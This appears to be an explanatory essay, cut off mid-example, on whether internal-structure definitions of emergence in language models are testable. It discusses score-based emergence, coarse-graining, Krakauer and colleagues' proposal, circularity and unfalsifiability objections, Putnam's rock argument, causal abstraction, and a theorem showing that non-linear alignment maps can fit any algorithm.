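# Are internal-structure definitions of emergence in language models testable, or do they only redescribe?

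## What does it mean to define emergence by internal structure?

Emergence is a term from the study of complex systems for properties that a whole has and its parts lack. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) gives the example of a lump of gold, which is shiny even though a single gold atom is not. In the early 2020s, researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to use the word more narrowly, for abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models get bigger. This is a score-based definition, since the evidence for emergence is a rise in test scores. Some complexity scientists think test scores are the wrong evidence. They would call an ability emergent only if the network has formed a new, simpler internal representation that produces it. This is an internal-structure definition.

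### Looking inside a network

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to predict the training text better. Programmers write the learning procedure, but they don't enter rules of grammar or facts about apples by hand, as CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, points out. Developers periodically save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints. Scale refers loosely to the computing power used in training, the number of weights and the amount of data, which tend to grow together.

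Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes, layer by layer, as it turns an input text into a prediction. They change with each input, while the weights of a finished model stay fixed. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information the network may use.

Anyone who holds the weights can read off all of these numbers, but a list of several billion numbers doesn't explain how the network works. For example, a researcher might want to know how a network adds 347 and 285. It might work column by column and carry a one when a column reaches ten, as schoolchildren do, or it might use a very different method. The researcher could start with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations, in this case whether the units column carries. If the probe gives the right answer on new sums, the activations contain that information.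 This doesn't show that the network uses it, a point Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

To find out whether the network uses the information the probe found, the researcher must intervene by overwriting part of the activations and watching the output. She runs the network on a sum with a carry, copies the activations where the probe found the carry, and pastes them into a run on a sum without one. If the tens digit of the answer goes up by one, the network was relying on that information. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because networks often hold the same information in several places. A fuller account would identify a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and the connections between them that produces the behaviour. For addition, the circuit might consist of the parts that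 detect the carry and the parts that pass it to the next column.

### The definition by test scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the score-based definition: an ability is emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones do not, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a graph of score against scale, scores stay near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rise well above chance.

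Three-digit addition became the standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats figures from earlier work in which a model with 6 billion weights gets 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. The threshold size varies between models. On a benchmark that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, Wei and colleagues put it at 13 billion weights for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA, and they expected better training data to lower it.

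Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises steadily with scale. Exact-match scoring gives credit only when all L tokens are right, so the score is roughly p to the power L. For three-digit answers, the addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% are what one would expect if the chance of getting a single digit right rose from about 22% to 43% to 93%, a much less dramatic rise. This calculation treats the digits as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they are not, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

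"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of tokens that would need correcting, which is about L(1 − p) for an answer of L tokens that are each correct with probability p. On this metric, performance improved smoothly as the models grew. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had labelled by hand on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

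Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, though they thought this was only part of the explanation. The replacement metrics also have faults. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is off by only one token but wrong by 7,000. CSET notes that a model that can almost do a task may be little more useful in practice than one that can't do it at all.

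The dispute was still unresolved in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) gives both the 2022 definition and the 2023 objection. The newer evidence, much of which Berti and colleagues review, is mixed. Du and colleagues found jumps that survived a switch to continuous metrics. Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two collections of published models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small networks at each scale, identical except for their random starting points, and the results fell into two clusters, failures and successes. The share of successes rose smoothly with scale, so a curve drawn from one run per scale could look abrupt or gradual by chance. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that identifying which changes in behaviour reflect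 real changes in a network's mechanisms remains an open problem. A score-based definition does not help with that problem because it does not mention mechanisms.

### Coarse-graining and screening off

The rival definition comes from physics. Describing water in a pipe molecule by molecule would require the position and momentum of every particle. Engineers instead treat the water as a continuous fluid and predict its flow very well from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure.

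Two separate things make this possible, coarse-graining and screening off. Coarse-graining is a many-to-one map from detailed states of a system to fewer, larger-scale states. For example, an enormous number of molecular arrangements correspond to the same pressure. A large-scale variable screens off the details when they add nothing to a prediction made from that variable. Let x be the detailed state, c(x) the coarse-grained state and Y whatever one wants to predict. Then c screens off x with respect to Y if P(Y | x) = P(Y | c(x)). If pressure screens off the molecular details, someone who knew the state of every molecule would predict Y no better than someone with a pressure gauge. In practice the equality is only approximate, and it holds for some choices of Y but not others.

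Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A map that keeps every detail screens off perfectly without simplifying anything, and lumping all states together gives the simplest possible map, which predicts nothing. Physicists want both properties together and call the result an effective theory, one that works at its own level without reference to the level below.

Column addition is a small example of the same form. A lookup table for the sums of two three-digit numbers would need 810,000 entries, one for each ordered pair. The method taught in school handles one column at a time, with two digits and a possible carry, so it needs only 200 cases. These reduce to 20 possible column totals, from 0 to 19, because the rest of the calculation is the same whether a total came from 7 and 5 or from 8 and 4. A network that learned to use column totals would have found a coarse-graining of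 its inputs, and its internal calculation would be simpler than the lookup table.

### The proposal of Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes internal structure as the test of emergence. It would reserve the word for cases where a model succeeds at a task and has formed new coarse-grained internal representations that are responsible for the success. At a minimum, someone who claims emergence has to identify coarse-grained variables that form an effective mechanism for the behaviour. The mechanism must explain or predict what the model does at that higher level. It must also screen off the underlying weights and activations, meaning that once the coarse-grained variables are known, those details add nothing to the explanation or prediction.

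The minimum does not require suddenness. Fluid dynamics describes water well without any jump. The two definitions can therefore classify the same ability differently. An ability that improves gradually may count as emergent by internal structure if a new representation lies behind it, while a large leap on a benchmark may not. This is consistent with McKenzie, who lists discontinuity and unpredictability among the features that people associate with emergence without having shown them to be necessary or sufficient. But McKenzie's own criterion is novelty, meaning a property of the whole that the parts lack, rather than compression. Krakauer and colleagues admit that science has no single accepted definition of emergence.

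Beyond the minimum they give five conditions, and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: as generic components are added, a new internal organisation arises that allows a new and more economical description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation again allows a new description.
- Compression: the model forms compressed internal representations and exploits them to work more accurately or efficiently.
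- Novel bases: the model finds new elementary functions, an internal "alphabet" in which it encodes regularities.
- Generalization: what the system acquired on one task also serves it on different tasks.

The list is less strict than it looks because it sets no threshold for what counts as emergence, and its last condition, taken alone, concerns behaviour rather than coarse-graining. The definition therefore depends mostly on the minimum requirement.

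Krakauer and colleagues apply their definition to double descent, in which a network's error on unseen data falls, then rises, then falls again as the network grows. They don't accept this curve as the sign of emergence that some researchers took it to be, because plain linear regression can produce the same curve. They are more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on an image network, which offers evidence of internal reorganisation as well as the curve. The peak of the curve coincided with a qualitative change in the statistics of the learned weights, which suggested that the network had acquired a new set of elementary features.

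### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Physicists are not expected to look inside a crystal before calling its properties emergent. The reason to expect this for a language model depends on a distinction between two kinds of system. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure. Its silicon and oxygen atoms follow the same few rules throughout, and no one designed, trained or selected them to have this effect. Krakauer and colleagues call such systems "knowledge-out" because simple, nearly identical parts give rise to complex structure. Organisms, brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems. They take in large amounts of structured information from a complex environment, and learning or adaptation adjusts each component individually.

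In a knowledge-in system, a new ability may be only what training put there. A pocket calculator adds flawlessly using orderly internal mechanisms, but we don't call its arithmetic emergent, because engineers built it in. Language models might be more like calculators than they appear. Neural networks can in principle approximate any function, and training on a huge body of text might amount to programming them with one function after another. At the extreme, the network would acquire an internal counterpart for every regularity in its data and would not need a coarse-grained model.

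Such a system could still produce sudden jumps. Krakauer and colleagues compare it to a program that fails until its author adds the final control loop. Performance then jumps from zero to perfect without anything having emerged. A high score could also come from memorised examples or shortcuts that happen to suit the test. They also distrust the analogy between scale and temperature, because temperature is a single quantity that an experimenter can raise, whereas "scale" refers to billions of interdependent weights, a large body of interdependent text, or both.

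This is a good argument against inferring emergence from a performance curve, since a lookup table, a set of shortcuts and a true carrying procedure could all score 80% on three-digit sums. It is less clear about how to distinguish emergence from the results of training. Krakauer and colleagues say they would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it, but they allow that trained systems can have coarse-grained properties that screen off the details. A network that developed a carrying procedure through training on millions of sums would seem to fit both descriptions.

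They find the evidence for emergence in language models provocative but incomplete, even for the network trained on moves of the board game Othello that seems to keep an internal model of the board. They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as using a few compact ideas, often connected by analogy, to solve a broad range of problems. They think language models may have emergent capabilities but have not been shown to have emergent intelligence.

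### How later work has received the proposal

Krakauer and colleagues cited the survey by Berti and colleagues as an example of how the literature had lost sight of effective theories. The revised survey quotes Krakauer and colleagues' definition and uses it to judge the evidence for any reported ability. It asks whether a low-dimensional circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the weights. However, the survey still selects and arranges its material by the 2022 definition, and it reports that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested against the stricter standard. Interpretability research has begun to provide the evidence for a handful of them.

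Replying to the proposal in *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Kilov (2026) welcomes it as a clear measure but objects to its standard for intelligence. People are poor at the analogical leaps it emphasises. In one experiment, participants read about a general who splits his army to take a fortress, and were then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays. Only 3 of 15 thought of using converging weak rays without a hint that the story was relevant. Chess masters also lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a large stock of specialised patterns, and that a machine with millions of them could count as generally intelligent. This objection does not challenge the definition of emergent capability, but it does suggest that a system could be very capable without the compression that Krakauer and colleagues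 look for.

Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for qualitative shifts in either behaviour or internal representations. They do not assume that the two coincide, since a mechanism can develop gradually while the ability it supports appears all at once. Under this usage, researchers have to check case by case whether an internal reorganisation underlies a given jump in ability.

An internal-structure definition of emergence is testable if researchers can use it to predict what they should find in a network and to say in advance what finding would show them to be wrong. Otherwise, it only redescribes, in terms of variables and mechanisms, an ability already known from test scores. A sceptic will say that analysts look for a simpler representation only once they know the ability is there, and that a network has so many possible descriptions that one will always fit.

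## Is the definition circular or impossible to refute?

No published reply to Krakauer and colleagues appears to make the sceptic's full case. Kilov, their most direct critic, does not challenge the definition of emergent capability. He thinks the wider framework suggests practical tests, such as measuring how many examples a system needs or how well it transfers a skill to a new task with little modification. Parts of the sceptical case appear in other work on emergence, and philosophers have argued for decades about similar problems with evolutionary fitness and the reality of beliefs.

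The case against the definition contains four separate charges: that the definition is circular, that no evidence could refute a claim of emergence, that analysts choose the representation after the fact, and that calling an ability "emergent" adds nothing to saying that the network learned it.

### The definition as a schema

The charges are easier to assess if we write the definition as a schema with blanks to fill in. An ability A is emergent in a network if there is at least one map c, from a class C of permitted maps, that is simple enough, predictive enough and used by the network. In symbols, some c in C must satisfy

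K(c) ≤ k, D(c) ≤ d and U(c) ≥ u.

K(c) is the complexity of the simplified description. D(c) is the accuracy lost by predicting the network's behaviour from c(x) instead of the detailed state x, and it is zero when x adds no predictive information beyond c(x). U(c) measures how much the network relies on c(x), for example by the share of interventions on c(x) that change the output as expected. Their respective thresholds are k, d and u.

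Krakauer and colleagues do not write their definition this way, and they give no values for these terms. Rizi's definition in *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) is closer to this form. He says emergence is present when "there exists a many-to-one map" from a detailed theory to a larger-scale one that remains predictive. The map has to work within a tolerance and minimise a measure of distortion, and the investigator chooses both. Rizi does not require the system itself to use the map.

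The verdict on any ability therefore depends on the choice of map class, scores and thresholds. Addition shows how much the scores matter. Suppose a network adds every pair of three-digit numbers correctly, and let c group the 810,000 pairs by their sum. The 1,799 possible sums, from 200 to 1,998, predict the network's answers perfectly. The network also relies on this variable in a weak sense, since overwriting the answer just before the network prints it changes the output. If K counts groups, the map is simple, and addition would be emergent even in a network that had memorised all 810,000 answers. If K instead counts the cases in the procedure that produces the answer, a network that memorised the answers needs 810,000 cases and fails, while one that uses column addition needs 200 and passes.

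Complexity scientists have proposed several scores. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) mentions one based on how much causal information a description carries and another based on how nearly reversible its dynamics are. It also points out that a coarse-graining that lumps every state into one can meet formal conditions of consistency and soundness, even though it predicts nothing.

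The class of permitted maps, C, matters just as much. Suppose the network stores each column total in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can recover. If C contains only weighted sums, no permitted map will find the totals, and the ability does not count as emergent. If C contains every mathematical function, the map can do the addition itself. Theorists have proved that, under mild assumptions, maps this flexible can match practically any network to any algorithm.

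Thresholds cause little trouble in physics. Rizi notes that the temperature of N particles is well defined up to a relative fluctuation of about 1/√N. A gram of air has about 10²² molecules, so the fluctuation is around one part in a hundred billion, and the temperature counts as well defined under any sensible threshold. For 100 particles the fluctuation would be 10%, and the choice of threshold would matter.

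Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, trained small neural networks to predict chaotic systems and scored how emergent the learned representations were. The score was the information a representation carried about its own next state, minus the sum of what each of the network's 500 fixed units carried about that state. A score above zero is enough to establish emergence by this criterion. The score stayed negative throughout training because the sum counts information shared between units many times, so Rajpal and Goodman interpreted only its changes. It fell for about the first 10 of 100 passes through the training data and then rose. They could not have claimed emergence at any point using the zero threshold, but emergence increased for most of training if judged by the direction of change. That trend also depended on how finely they sampled the data in time.

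*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) argues that emergence which appears or disappears depending on the choice of measure "is not a reliable scientific concept". This criticism is aimed at score-based definitions, but it applies equally to internal-structure definitions unless something fixes the three choices. The paper's own definition settles part of this in advance by restricting the process. For example, every position in the system must follow the same update rule, a requirement that researchers can check before seeing any results.

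### The observer's coarse-graining and the network's

Sometimes only the person describing a system uses a coarse-graining, and sometimes the system uses it too. The Game of Life is a clear example of the first. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, recommends it to anyone thinking about levels of description. It is a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who tracks gliders can predict much of what will happen without calculating every cell. But each cell responds only to its neighbours, and gliders aren't part of the rules.

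For a network to use a coarse-graining, its later layers must respond to the coarse-grained variable and ignore the details that variable leaves out. A researcher can test both requirements with addition. She copies the activations that encode the units column from a sum with 7 + 5 into a run with 8 + 4. If the network works with column totals, the answer should stay the same, since both make 12. If she copies the activations from 7 + 6 instead, the last digit of the answer should go up by one.

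Krakauer and colleagues are not entirely clear about whether the model itself must use the coarse-grained variables they require. Variables that exist only in an observer's description could meet their minimum requirement. However, they also call these variables internal, and their compression condition requires the model to exploit its compressed representations. They think the strongest evidence of emergence through compression is that a system "operates directly on the coarse-grained degrees of freedom".

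Philosophers have disagreed similarly about beliefs. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour is also a pattern of structures in their brains. Dennett thought this requirement was too strong, because many small causes can add up to a regularity that no component represents. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. He illustrated the point with two sets of images that can both be described efficiently as a row of five black bars. A program made one set by printing clean bars and adding noise, and the other by scattering dots around five centres and then repeatedly sharpening the contrast.

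Anyone who defines emergence by internal structure has to agree with Fodor here, because behaviour alone cannot tell memorising from carrying. This makes the definition harder to satisfy, but it gives its defenders a better reply to the charge of circularity.

### Circularity

The charge is that analysts identify the representation only as whatever explains A, and then cite it as the explanation of A. Biologists have faced the same complaint about "the survival of the fittest". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* recounts critics' argument that if fitness means rate of reproduction, the principle means only that organisms which reproduce more leave more offspring. Some biologists gave critics grounds for the complaint. In 1968, C. H. Waddington described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

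The usual reply is that fitness is a propensity to leave a certain number of offspring. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a very fit animal can die in an accident before it breeds. Because the actual number of offspring can differ from the number an organism has a propensity to leave, the claim that fitter organisms usually leave more offspring is not a tautology.

A similar reply works for representations, provided that they have consequences beyond A. If certain activations encode the carry from the units column, pasting in a carry should change the network's answer to 341 + 285 from 626 to 636. The network's record of correct answers doesn't imply this mistake, so claiming that the activations encode the carry isn't just another way of saying that the network can add.

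Grouping pairs of numbers by their sum fails this test. The grouping predicts the network's answer only because it contains the answer. If a researcher overwrites 626 with 636 just before the output, the network will print 636, but so would any network that can print an answer. The circularity objection therefore holds for many coarse-grainings that exist only in an observer's description, but it is much weaker for those that an intervention has shown the network uses.

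The fitness debate also suggests a difficulty that interventions do not remove. The simplest propensity definition, by which x is fitter than y if x will probably leave more offspring, has counterexamples. Suppose each parent in one population leaves two offspring every year, while each parent in another leaves one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but over two years the first population grows fourfold and the second only threefold. The philosopher Robert Brandon dealt with such cases by subtracting "some function" of the variance, but biologists can specify that function only after studying the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is a set of indefinitely many measures of fitness, not a definition of it.

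The schema for emergence faces the same objection if analysts fill in K, D and U differently for each ability. Pence and Ramsey have proposed a single formula for fitness, based on long-run growth across all of an organism's possible lines of descent, and they state the conditions under which it gives a definite value. Researchers who study networks may be able to solve the problem in a similar way, by committing to one formula for all abilities.

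### Unfalsifiability

The schema requires only that some suitable map exists, and claims that something exists are hard to refute. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, discusses the statement "There are white ravens". One white raven would prove it, but no number of black ones would disprove it, because nobody can search the whole world. Natural laws, by contrast, rule things out. The conservation of energy implies that there are no perpetual motion machines, so a single working one would refute it.

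A claim of emergence concerns one network and not the whole world, but the class of maps can be just as hard to search. If the class is open-ended, the claim is impossible to refute, because when a researcher has tried a thousand maps without success, a defender can still reply that she has not tried the right one. This reply fails if researchers can search the class completely. For example, there are infinitely many weighted sums of a network's activations, but a standard calculation finds the one that best fits a given set of data. If even that one predicts badly, no map in the class will predict well.

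Popper's argument also implies that denials of emergence are easier to refute than claims of it. Someone who denies that a model's arithmetic is emergent is saying that no permitted map is simple, predictive and used by the network, and a single map with all three properties would refute this. Krakauer and colleagues mostly avoid the risk of refutation, since they call the evidence for emergence in language models incomplete and do not say that emergence is absent.

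Scientists sometimes make good use of existential claims. The periodic table implied that there was an element with atomic number 72, but every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. Chemists then knew what to look for and found hafnium. Popper concluded that an existential statement is unfalsifiable in isolation but can make a wider theory more testable.

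The counterpart of Bohr's theory would be an account of which abilities require a new representation and what form it should take. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that no such account exists: "We do not yet have a theory with respect to capabilities themselves". They cannot predict which tasks a network will master simply by growing and which require a qualitative change inside it. Their claims are also harder to refute because they would use the word "emergence" when one or more of five conditions hold. That allows 31 combinations, so a claim that fails on compression might still hold on criticality.

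However, they refuse to call some cases emergent, such as double descent. This shows that they reject weak evidence, but nobody had searched a network for a suitable map and shown that none existed.

Their doubts about the Othello network are better evidence that the definition excludes something. They note that another study described the network's internal model of the board as a "bag of heuristics", and that there was only weak evidence that the network used this model to predict legal moves. A large collection of heuristics would fail the definition's requirement of simplicity, and a board model that the network ignored would fail its requirement of use. Researchers could in principle establish either failure.

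### Selection after the fact

Even if the class of maps is searchable, an analyst who already knows the ability can keep trying maps until one fits. If she tests 1,000 worthless maps and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass. If she then tests those ten on fresh data, again with a 1% chance each, the expected number of false successes falls to 0.1. Fresh data are therefore a strong safeguard, but only if she fixes the maps before looking at the data.

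This objection applies to both kinds of coarse-graining. An analyst who intervenes on a network still chooses which activations to overwrite and may report only the attempt that worked.

Dennett suggests a way of accounting for such choices. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the dots form five bars with a few strays, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the strays. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can produce that description. Naming the picture "F" and sending only that letter doesn't save any bits, because a general system would need a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, and those names would take up to 900 bits each.

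The same accounting can penalise an analyst for searching widely. Specifying one map out of a million takes about 20 bits, and a map with millions of adjustable numbers may take more bits to describe than it saves. If K(c) includes these bits, a map that fits only because the analyst tried so many will look less simple. She still has some discretion, because the penalty depends on the language she uses to describe the maps. Dennett's criterion also requires only that a shorter description exist, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the criterion is unmet.

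Several maps may pass even with these precautions, and analysts of real networks often find more than one circuit for the same behaviour. Dennett imagines two people who see different patterns in the same data and bet on what comes next. He holds that if both do better than chance, both patterns are real, even when the two people disagree about an important case. By this standard, an ability can still count as emergent when rival maps pass, since the schema requires only one, though the rivals do cast doubt on any claim to have found *the* mechanism. With a network, unlike with a person's beliefs, researchers can often look for an intervention for which the rival maps predict different outputs.

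### Redescription

The remaining objection is that "addition is emergent in this network" means only "this network learned to add". Krakauer and colleagues themselves give it some support. They think familiar ideas such as learning and compression are enough to describe most of what people call emergent in language models, and they observe that people often say "trained" or "learned" instead of "emergent" when they discuss systems that adapt.

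They also concede that every engineered system has to screen off irrelevant details, which implies that a pocket calculator meets their minimum requirement. They exclude it because engineers built the arithmetic in, but that is a fact about the calculator's origin, not its internal structure. If an engineer wrote by hand the exact weights that another network had learned, the two networks would be identical inside, but the same reason would exclude only the handwritten one.

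A definition is a convention about how to use a word, so no observation can show that it is false, but some conventions are more useful than others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) that one should judge an exact replacement for an everyday concept partly by its fruitfulness, meaning how many general laws or theorems it helps people state. In his example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which had once included whales, with a narrower one that was more fruitful because its members have more in common. Berti and colleagues similarly read Krakauer and colleagues' proposal as normative rather than purely descriptive.

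By Carnap's standard, the word "emergent" is worth having if it supports predictions that "learned" does not. Dennett makes a similar demand of patterns, remarking that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrologers' elaborate system of them. The claim that a network adds by columns supports such predictions. The network should correctly add pairs of numbers that were missing from its training data, and perhaps longer numbers if it reuses the same procedure for each column. A network that had only memorised its sums should fail at both. Krakauer and colleagues expect benefits of this kind, writing that high-level descriptions provide "levers for control and design", but their examples are bridges and economies, not language models.

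Even good data can leave it unclear whether a measure is fruitful or only redescribes. Rajpal and Goodman also trained control networks on scrambled targets, such as the same sequence in shuffled order. The emergence score fell at first, as it had in the ordinary networks, but it never recovered. By the end of training, the score had risen about 115 nats (a unit of information) more in the ordinary networks than in the controls. This is good evidence that the score was not measuring noise. But the scrambled targets had no order in time for a network to learn, so a score that merely tracked learning would have shown the same difference. Their earlier work on the same kind of network is better evidence against redescription, because the degree of emergence predicted how well a network would generalise to dynamical systems it had not seen in training.

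## Can a matching description always be found after the fact?

An analyst who tries a thousand maps may find one that fits by luck. The sceptic's stronger objection is that, for a very broad class of systems, a map that fits is mathematically certain to exist. Philosophers have debated a version of this claim since 1988, when Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Computer scientists proved a similar result about neural networks in 2025.

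### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument concerns finite-state automata, machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. One such automaton has three states, A, B and C, and moves from A to B, from B to A, and from C to A. If it starts in A, its first six states are A, B, A, B, A, B. Radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Over six minutes it goes through states s₁ to s₆, one for each minute. If A stands for "s₁, s₃ or s₅" and B for "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B, A, B, and by Putnam's standard it has implemented the automaton. Shagrir recounts a similar claim in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, by John Searle, who argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

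Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that a real implementation must support counterfactuals, meaning claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Putnam's map describes only one run. If a cloud had covered the sun in the third minute, the rock might have entered a state that the map does not include. The run also never visited C, so nothing in the rock corresponds to C or to the rule that C leads to A. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, later defended a weaker claim, that over a finite period every open system implements an automaton's trace, the sequence of states from a single run.

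Counterfactuals are easier to satisfy than this reply suggests, as Chalmers himself shows. Suppose the rock contains a clock that steps reliably through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we can read the clock's first four steps as A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, we can read them as C, A, B, A. Every rule of the automaton now holds, even on runs that never take place. If someone had set the dial to 2 at the start, the system would have started in C and moved to A.

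Automata with inputs and outputs are harder to implement, because the system must at least produce the right outputs. But if it does, and also has a dial and a record of all its inputs, it implements every automaton that produces those outputs. Chalmers's example is a machine that outputs 0 for every input. With a dial and an input record added, it implements a machine that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. Each sequence of inputs leaves a different record, so a map can pair each record with whatever state the prime-checker would be in after those inputs.

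Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive and avoids it by requiring an automaton whose states have several parts. Each part must match a separate region of the physical system and be able to vary independently of the others. Very few systems have the right dependencies among their parts to implement a complex automaton of this kind.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study neural networks test similar claims with a method called causal abstraction. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) present it as an account of what it takes for any system, such as a brain or a neural network, to implement an algorithm. One of their examples is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the subject has to judge whether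 that relation is the same for both pairs. A plausible algorithm checks whether the left pair match, checks whether the right pair match, and compares the results.

To test whether a network uses this algorithm, the analyst needs an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network with a simple map. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the objects in the left pair. These numbers are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so the map checks whether the two neurons have the same value. Trained networks rarely allow such a simple map. In an earlier study of a network trained on the task, researchers found no set of neurons that held these variables. They found the variables only after rotating the activations, which meant replacing them with new coordinates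 that were each a weighted sum of the old ones.

The test is a swap intervention, like pasting in a carry, but made in the map's coordinates. The analyst uses the map φ to translate the activations from a base input and a source input, copies the coordinates for one variable from the source run into the base run, translates the result back with φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network. Suppose the base input has a left pair that differ and a right pair that match, so the correct answer is no. If the analyst swaps in the left-pair variable from a source whose left pair match, the algorithm's answer becomes yes.

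Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network outputs what the proposed algorithm predicts. If the output matches the prediction after 9,000 of 10,000 swaps, the accuracy is 90%. When two answers are equally common, guessing would score about 50%.

Researchers usually find the map φ by training it. They freeze the network's weights, adjust φ so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible, and then measure accuracy on held-out swaps. But because φ is trained on the algorithm's answers, a flexible enough φ can learn the task itself.

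### A proof that a map exists

How far this can go is the subject of a theorem by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If φ can be any invertible function, then for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, there is a φ that gives 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. The theorem has four other conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
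- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one to spare in each layer.

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Actual inputs and swaps can produce only countably many activation patterns, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each pattern a different number in every coordinate. A single coordinate then identifies the whole input, as Chalmers's input memory does, and the input determines the value of any variable in the algorithm.

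A swap combines coordinates from two inputs, and usually no ordinary run produces that combination, so nothing yet determines where φ⁻¹ should send it. The proof sends it to activations from which the network will give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough such activations, because a small enough change in them leaves the output the same.

In this construction, the map computes the answer and the network only outputs it. The map for three-digit addition would have to cover about 656 billion combinations, one for each pairing of a base sum with a source sum. Such a map would exist even for a network that had memorised all 810,000 sums, provided the network met the other conditions, and that network would pass this test for adding by columns. Under the schema for emergence, every correct algorithm would get perfect scores for prediction and for use by the network, so only the limit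 on complexity could exclude any of them.

The conditions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely gives different inputs different activations when its weights are random, ignoring computer rounding. They also gave a small trained network 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations. The condition on outputs can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but this seems to be rare in practice. The theorem still applies if the parts must be separate, as Chalmers requires, because φ redraws the boundaries between parts before the analyst assigns variables to them.

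### Maps that fit random networks

The proof shows that a map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity and compared their accuracy. The simplest used individual neurons, the linear ones rotated the activations, and the non-linear ones were invertible neural networks with up to ten layers.

They first tested a network with three layers of 16 neurons that was more than 99% accurate on a version of the matching-pairs task. Interchange-intervention accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, but with linear maps it fell sharply in the third layer, which on its own might suggest that the network used the variables early and then discarded them. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

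However, no map worked for one algorithm, which copies the first object and does the rest of the task in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50%. A non-linear map could fit over 99% of 1,000 training swaps but less than 55% of 1.28 million, probably because it was too small to fit the complicated function described in the proof. Geiger and colleagues stress how hard it was to learn such maps, but it was hard only for this algorithm.

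The main test on language models used indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. For example, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar ..." should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second in a single internal variable, then outputs the other name. If the analyst replaces the variable's value with the one from a sentence whose giver was named first, the algorithm's answer for the mango sentence changes to "Kristi".

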